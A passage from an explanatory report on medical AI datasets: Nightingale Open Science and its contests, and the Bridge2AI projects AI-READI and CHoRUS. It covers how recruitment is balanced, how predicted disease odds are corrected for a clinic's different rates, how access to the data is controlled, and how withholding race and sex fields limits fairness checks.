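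The founders respond to some of this by arguing that images vary less between places than health records do, because a chest X-ray taken in India looks much like one taken in San Francisco, while doctors' habits of recording diagnoses differ much more. If so, a model trained on one hospital's images should work better at other hospitals than a model trained on that hospital's records. The hospital shortcut that Compton and colleagues found in chest X-ray models suggests this is optimistic.

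Nightingale does allow a strong test of whether one kind of model works in a different population. Its silent heart attack dataset from California records whether part of the heart's wall moves abnormally, and researchers in rural Tamil Nadu have recorded the same thing in people there. A developer could train a model on ECGs from one population and test it on the other, using a label that means the same in both. The Indian data may also be less affected by selective labelling if the researchers decided who was tested, as is usual in a field study. Few public collections allow a comparison between two such different places.

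### Contests, models and papers

Nightingale ran its own contest on the breast cancer data, in which teams predicted the stage of each cancer from the slides. Dossou and colleagues, from universities in Canada and the United States, produced a winning entry. They took ten networks already trained on ordinary photographs and continued the training on biopsy slides. Each network predicted a stage from 0 to 4 for every slide, and the average over a biopsy's slides was its prediction for the patient. They scored the results by mean squared error:

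error = average of (predicted stage − actual stage)²

A perfect model would score 0. The best single network scored 0.83. Averaging the predictions of all ten networks lowered the score to 0.63, and averaging only the networks that scored below 1 lowered it to 0.55. The square root of 0.55 is about 0.74, so the winning predictions were typically off by about three quarters of a stage.

That score is hard to judge. Suppose half the cancers were stage 1, a quarter stage 0 and a quarter stage 2. A program that always answered "stage 1" would score 0.5, better than the winner. The real data also include stages 3 and 4, which would make that program do worse, but the paper doesn't report what it would have scored. The team also shrank each slide from as many as a billion pixels to about 50,000 (224 by 224). Individual cells aren't visible at that size, so the networks can have used only the broad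 pattern of the tissue. The paper also doesn't break the errors down by race or age.

The AIM-AHEAD contest, which ran from 23 May to 23 June 2023, was meant to fill that gap. Entrants tried to predict cancer stage in minority patients better than a baseline model did. Teams of up to five adults living legally in the United States could enter, and the organisers especially encouraged researchers from underrepresented groups. Every team had to publish its code, and finalists won travel to a meeting in Washington and a chance to publish. The contest was a well-designed training exercise because newcomers could work on real slides without years of negotiation, but with 842 patients it was a limited test of fairness, whatever the winning score.

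Other groups have worked on the ECGs. Joshi and colleagues compared classical machine learning with deep networks at detecting abnormal heart wall movement from the ECG alone. The data from Tamil Nadu led to a similar tool for places without ultrasound. It uses a $60 handheld ECG device to predict whether a hospital scan would find the abnormality, so that a clinic could offer statins and other preventive drugs to the people most likely to benefit. The tool is a proof of concept, but it tackles the problem that Nightingale's founders set out to solve, using a cheap signal, a label from a better test and patients whom most datasets leave out.

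The US National Bureau of Economic Research lists the 2023 emergency heart attack dataset in *ECG Waveform Data*, which should help economists find it. Much less published work uses Nightingale than MIMIC, which had a long head start. Nightingale's image files are also much larger, and researchers can analyse them only on its platform.

### Who can use it now

The joint Computational Precision Health program of UC San Francisco and UC Berkeley has taken the lead in hosting and managing the data, together with the University of Chicago's Center for Applied Artificial Intelligence. Chicago Booth's *Partnering to Advance the Future of AI in Health* announces the change and suggests uses for the data in teaching and research, such as predicting sudden cardiac death and knee pain.

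It is unclear whether researchers elsewhere can still get access. Chicago Booth calls Nightingale "open-access" in the announcement but says only that the data will be available to the Californian program. The program, Computational Precision Health, offers the data free to its researchers and students on its *Nightingale Open Science* page, which also gives an email address for anyone interested in working with the collection. Neuroanalytics' guide still has a link for requesting access. None of these sources excludes outsiders or promises the quick registration that Nightingale had at its launch. If access now depends on affiliation with a host university, Nightingale has become the kind of resource its founders complained about, one that is easy to use for people at certain institutions.

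In 2022 the founders said that Nightingale would soon expand to Cameroon and Tamil Nadu. The Tamil Nadu partnership produced a dataset, but Neuroanalytics' list includes none from Cameroon or anywhere else in Africa.

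## AI-READI and CHoRUS: collections designed for machine learning

Nightingale's staff worked mostly with images that hospitals had already made while treating patients. NIH's Bridge2AI programme has also paid research teams to design medical datasets for machine learning from the start. Two of its four data projects are relevant to who is included in medical datasets. AI-READI recruits volunteers with and without type 2 diabetes and gives them all the same tests, while CHoRUS pools intensive care data from hospitals across the United States.

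### Equal numbers by design

AI-READI aims to enrol 4,000 people aged 40 or over through university health systems in Birmingham, Alabama; San Diego; and Seattle. In November 2024 UW Medicine, the Seattle partner, described a plan to enrol 1,000 participants from each of four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian), with equal numbers of men and women. The plan also called for 1,000 people at each of four stages of disease: no diabetes, prediabetes or diabetes controlled by lifestyle, diabetes treated with tablets or injections other than insulin, and diabetes treated with insulin.

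Spreading 4,000 people evenly across four racial or ethnic groups, two sexes and four stages puts 125 in each of the 32 combinations. Asian people are 6.5% of American adults, so a sample of 4,000 that matched the population would have 260 Asian participants instead of 1,000, or about 32 for each combination of sex and stage if they were spread evenly. If a model detects 70% of the cases in a group of 125 patients, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With 32 patients, it is about 16.

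The four stages serve the project's main scientific aim, to learn how people develop diabetes and sometimes recover from it. The team will examine most participants only once, so it plans to order them by severity and infer the course of the disease from the sequence, much as a forester might infer how a tree grows from trees of different ages. This requires many people at every stage. It cannot show whether any one person is getting worse or recovering, and the stage that combines prediabetes with lifestyle-controlled diabetes probably includes both kinds of people. According to the project's trial registry entry, UC San Diego's *AI Ready and Exploratory Atlas for Diabetes Insights*, the team will follow 10% of participants over time.

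Equal cells also give every racial group the same mix of stages, so a model gains nothing by recognising a patient's race and guessing the diagnosis from it. This removes the kind of shortcut that Compton and colleagues found in chest X-ray models trained on data from two hospitals.

### What balance costs

The disease rates in a balanced sample are artificial. Half of the planned AI-READI participants take medicine for diabetes, simply because two of the four stages consist of people who do. A model trained to recognise medicated diabetes from a photograph of the eye will learn that one person in two has it, and its predicted risks will be far too high in a clinic where the true figure is one in ten. If the developer knows both rates, the correction is simple:

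adjusted odds = predicted odds × (odds of disease in the clinic / odds of disease in the dataset)

The odds are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. A prediction of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds are 1 in the dataset and 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, in the clinic, so the adjusted odds are 1.5 × 0.11, or 0.17, which is a probability of about 14%. A doctor who saw the uncorrected 60% would think the patient's risk was about four times as high as it is.

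A single correction does not work if the true rates differ between groups. If 10% of one group in the clinic and 20% of another have medicated diabetes, the same 60% prediction should become 14% for a patient in the first group and 27% for a patient in the second. The hospital then has to use each patient's race or ethnicity, or find out what explains the difference and include that in the model.

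The formula also assumes that people with the disease are similar in the dataset and in the clinic. AI-READI plans for half of its medicated participants to use insulin, so severe disease is probably overrepresented. If a model catches 90% of insulin users and 60% of people on other drugs, its sensitivity among these participants is 75%. In a clinic where one medicated patient in five uses insulin, it falls to 66%. Reporting sensitivity separately for each stage avoids this problem.

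Disease rates in UK Biobank and All of Us are also distorted, but the distortion comes from who volunteered, and researchers have to estimate it. AI-READI's designers chose most of the distortion in their data, which makes it easier to correct.

### Who can join

*A Manual of Procedures* (Matthies, Edberg and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment. Staff draw names from the records of people who had a medical encounter at one of the three health systems between 2020 and 2025. They send each person a letter, then a week later email those with an email address on file. Invitations go out in waves, and staff change the mix of people they invite if recruitment of one group falls behind.

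This method misses people who had no contact with those three systems, including many who rarely see a doctor. Participants must also speak and read English. This rule probably excludes more people from the Hispanic and Asian groups, which were meant to make up half of the cohort, than from the others. Each group can therefore reach its target of 1,000 without some of the people who are hardest for doctors to reach. The project also excludes pregnant women and people with type 1 diabetes.

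Participants fill in questionnaires, attend a clinic visit of three to four hours, usually during working hours, and complete ten days of monitoring at home. They receive a $200 gift card after returning the devices. Volunteer bias is likely under these conditions, but AI-READI can measure it more easily than All of Us because it has contact and demographic details for everyone it invites. Its researchers could compare people who joined with people who did not, as Fry and colleagues did for UK Biobank.

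The original four groups did not include Native Americans. According to the current NIH summary of the grant, the project will consult tribes about collecting similar data from a Native American cohort.

### Balance achieved in the first full year

The second release, in November 2024, covered 1,067 people examined between July 2023 and July 2024. Bridge2AI's *Flagship Dataset of Type 2 Diabetes from the AI-READI Project* (2024) gives the numbers in each group, and the table shows them as percentages. The release came divided into a training part, a validation part for tuning a model and a test part. The validation part, another 160 people, has nearly the same mix as the test part.

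| | Plan | All 1,067 people | Training part (747) | Test part (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 28.6% | 30.1% | 25.0% |
| Black | 25% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Asian | 25% | 23.1% | 22.4% | 25.0% |
| Hispanic | 25% | 21.0% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Women | 50% | 56.7% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| No diabetes | 25% | 35.6% | 39.1% | 25.6% |
| Prediabetes or lifestyle-controlled | 25% | 21.9% | 21.7% | 24.4% |
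| Tablets or non-insulin injections | 25% | 29.1% | 31.5% | 22.5% |
| Insulin | 25% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 26.3% |

The project came close to its plan for race and ethnicity but not for stage of disease. On the coverage score that Borza and colleagues use, where 0 means all groups are equal, the release scores 0.008 for race and ethnicity and 0.059 for stage. The release includes 380 people without diabetes but only 140 on insulin.

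The team kept the test set balanced, which left only 58 insulin users in the training set, or about seven for each combination of race and sex. The test set is also small, with 40 Asian people. About ten of them would be on insulin if the stages are spread evenly, so a result for Asian insulin users would be as uncertain as one based on the ten or so Asian patients who bled in the Fairlogue audit. The published counts cover one trait at a time, so they do not show how evenly participants are spread across the 32 cells.

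The third release of AI-READI came out on 1 December 2025 with 2,280 participants, according to FAIR Data Innovations Hub's *Version 3 of the AI-READI Dataset is Released* (2025). It contains 3.8 terabytes in more than 350,000 files, and the team also offers a 100-person version so that researchers can test their software before downloading everything. The data include retinal photographs and several kinds of retinal scan, ECGs, clinical data, ten days of blood glucose readings, heart rate and sleep data from a Garmin watch, and air measurements from each person's home.

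According to AI-READI's home page, *Artificial Intelligence Ready and Exploratory Atlas for Diabetes Insights*, more than 3,140 people had completed the clinic visit by about January 2026. About 120 people a month had completed it since the end of the period covered by the second data release, a pace that would have brought the total to 4,000 before enrolment was due to end in November 2026.

### What the open files leave out

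The public release omits sex, race and ethnicity, so researchers cannot use it to check whether a model works equally well for Black and white participants. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, by members of the project, explains that the team withheld these fields to prevent findings that might stigmatise particular groups.

| Public set | Controlled set |
|---|---|
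| Retinal images, ECGs, glucose, watch and home sensor data, laboratory results, surveys | Everything in the public set |
| No sex, race or ethnicity | Sex, race and ethnicity |
| No medications, health records or DNA sequence | Medications, health records and DNA sequence |
| No ZIP codes or car accident reports | ZIP codes and car accident reports |
| Type 2 diabetes research only | Any approved purpose |
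| Login, licence and a public statement of purpose | A signed data use agreement as well |

This removes much of the benefit of balanced recruitment for users of the public set. The test part still weights the four groups equally, so a model that fails one of them will score lower overall than it would on a mostly white test set. But a developer whose model has 90% sensitivity in three groups and 60% in the fourth will see only the overall 82.5%, and will not know whether any group has a problem, or which one. In principle, the project could avoid this by scoring models itself, using the withheld fields, and returning the results by group.

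The controlled set would solve the problem if researchers could easily get it, but according to AI-READI's undated *Data Sharing* page, the rules for access have not yet been written.

Users of the public set must log in through a system that verifies who they are, which works well for universities and poorly for people outside them. The project's website shows their names and what they plan to do with the data. The licence forbids them to pass the data on or try to identify anyone, and every downloaded file carries a hidden mark that can be traced to the user. The chest X-ray collections spread on Kaggle in undocumented copies, which these measures should make less likely here. The team had reason to worry about privacy because the measurements themselves are distinctive. Researchers have matched de-identified retinal images to the right person with 95% to 99% accuracy, although that requires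 another image of the same person for comparison.

By late October 2025, Bridge2AI had counted 539 approved requests for the second release.

### The racial target disappears

AI-READI originally stood for "Artificial Intelligence Ready and Equitable Atlas for Diabetes Insights". The project has since replaced "Equitable" with "Exploratory" and changed its recruitment target. The current NIH summary describes a cohort that will be balanced for stage of disease and does not mention race or sex. The home page lists only a target of 1,000 people at each stage. Matthies and colleagues write that the study will "encourage enrollment of several race/ethnicities" and approximately equal numbers of men and women, and that staff will adjust their sampling to balance the four stages.

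Some documents still use the old name or describe the old design. The UC San Diego registry entry uses the new name but still describes a study balanced by race, ethnicity and gender. FAIR Data Innovations Hub used the old name and described the old design in its December 2025 announcement. The screening questionnaire still asks about race and ethnicity, and according to the manual, the answers help to stratify enrolment.

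Federal policy probably caused the change in AI-READI's wording. The home page carried a notice that the repository was "under review for potential modification in compliance with Administration directives", like the notices other NIH archives posted in 2025. NIH also issued guidance for staff to have terms such as "health equity" replaced in grants, after which NIH could probably renegotiate and continue the funding, according to NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism,’*. The article is about grants in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI-READI.

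The change may have had little effect on who joined. The project kept its overall target of 4,000 participants and had already enrolled more than a quarter of them under the original plan. But under the manual, recruiters no longer have to make up a shortfall in, for example, Hispanic participants, who were the smallest group in the second release. A breakdown by race of the people who joined from 2025 onwards would show whether this affected who joined.

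The November 2024 release of the public dataset already lacked the sex and race fields, two months before the change of administration.

### Early models

Several teams have built models on AI-READI. *GluMind* (2025) forecasts blood glucose for people at the four stages of disease. AI-READI planned to balance its cohort across sex, race and severity, and *GluMind* describes it as balanced, but the release used in the paper had nearly three times as many people without diabetes as people on insulin.

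*SSM-CGM* (2025) also forecasts glucose. The team could use only the 741 participants with glucose readings, activity data and laboratory results, excluding more than a quarter of the cohort. To estimate when people had eaten, the team trained a meal detector on a separate dataset of 45 adults who had recorded their food in detail. Any errors the detector makes on people unlike those 45 will carry over into the forecasts.

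Other models use the eye images. *GrInAdapt* (2025) maps the retina's blood vessels in scans from different machines, which is a useful test because a model trained on one manufacturer's scanner may fail on another's. It reports 242 people in the prediabetes group and 320 in the group on tablets or non-insulin injections. Both numbers are higher than the official counts, even though the official cohort is slightly larger, so at least 15 people must have a different stage in the two counts. Comparisons between stages therefore depend slightly on which version of the labels a researcher uses. *Deep Learning–Derived Retinal Age Detects Cognitive Impairment* used 5,737 photographs to estimate how old participants' eyes looked and related the result to their scores on memory and thinking tests.

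Researchers who use the public files can compare their results by stage of diabetes but not by sex or race, so they cannot yet run the subgroup checks that the collection was designed to make possible. The gap also affects work unrelated to fairness. *A Multimodal Type 2 Diabetes Registry on DHIS2* (2026) describes a patient registry built on widely used open-source health software and filled with data from the third release. The registry has no field for sex because the data did not include it.

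### CHoRUS: intensive care from 14 hospitals

Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital lead CHoRUS (Patient-Focused Collaborative Hospital Repository Uniting Standards). Becker's Hospital Review puts its funding at $23.5 million. CHoRUS describes itself as a network of 20 academic centres, 14 of which supply data. It aims to build a dataset of more than 100,000 critically ill patients, according to the grant summary in NIH's *Bridge2AI*. Mayo Clinic's study page, *Equitable AI*, lists both children and adults among the patients.

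By November 2024, CHoRUS had data on 23,400 admissions from 14 hospitals, according to Bridge2AI's *CHORUS Dataset Documentation*. Each hospital had to upload a quarter of its planned total in the first year. The full plan is 100,000 admissions, so the hospitals seem to have nearly reached their combined first-year target of 25,000.

CHoRUS is still small compared with other intensive care collections. MIMIC-IV has four times as many intensive care stays from one hospital, and eICU has more than eight times as many from 208 hospitals. CRITICAL Consortium's *Data Access* describes another American collection, which covers more than 400,000 critical care patients and includes their outpatient records from before and after intensive care.

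CHoRUS adds detailed data from more than one place. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of vital signs, care plans, diagnoses and treatments, but eICU has no scans or continuous heart traces. CHoRUS has continuous signals from bedside monitors, medical images, doctors' notes and coded records, all for the same admissions. Azra Bihorac of the University of Florida, one of the project's leaders, said in a news release quoted by Becker's that large datasets with this level of detail had been "limited to single sites". Because CHoRUS covers 14 hospitals, a developer can train a model on ten and test it on the other four, using kinds of data that previously came mostly from Boston.

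For the first upload, CHoRUS asked hospitals to pick admissions at random from everyone treated in intensive care since January 2019 and to send data for the whole hospital stay. A random sample includes people who died or recovered within a day, whom many MIMIC studies leave out. Because the hospitals sample admissions rather than patients, one person can appear several times, so developers must avoid putting the same patient in both the training and test sets.

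Random selection reproduces each hospital's own mix of patients, so it does not improve coverage the way AI-READI's cells do. If 5% of the 23,400 admissions were of Asian patients and a tenth of those patients died, the data would include about 117 deaths among them. That is enough for a rough estimate of a model's sensitivity in that group overall, but only about eight deaths per hospital, too few to show whether the model fails Asian patients at any one of them. CHoRUS says it will use sampling methods to ensure a "balanced and diverse cohort", and according to its instructions, the second year's request will differ from the first.

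Like MIMIC, CHoRUS includes only academic centres. It covers more cities and a wider range of patients, but contains little information about small community hospitals, where staff may order fewer tests and send the sickest patients elsewhere. Researchers must apply for access and work in a secure cloud environment, as with All of Us.

### After the first stage

NIH plans a second stage of Bridge2AI that will use the existing datasets and develop ways to judge whether medical AI is trustworthy. Its forecast, *Bridge2AI Network for AI Health Science* (2026), describes three to five research centres with a total of about $7 million, starting in August 2027, and a separate research contract. The forecast includes no plans to recruit more participants or add hospitals. AI-READI's first-stage project was due to end in November 2026, about eight months before the new centres can begin. The centres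 will evaluate models built through the programme, so they could run the subgroup checks that AI-READI's public files do not allow if they get access to the controlled set.
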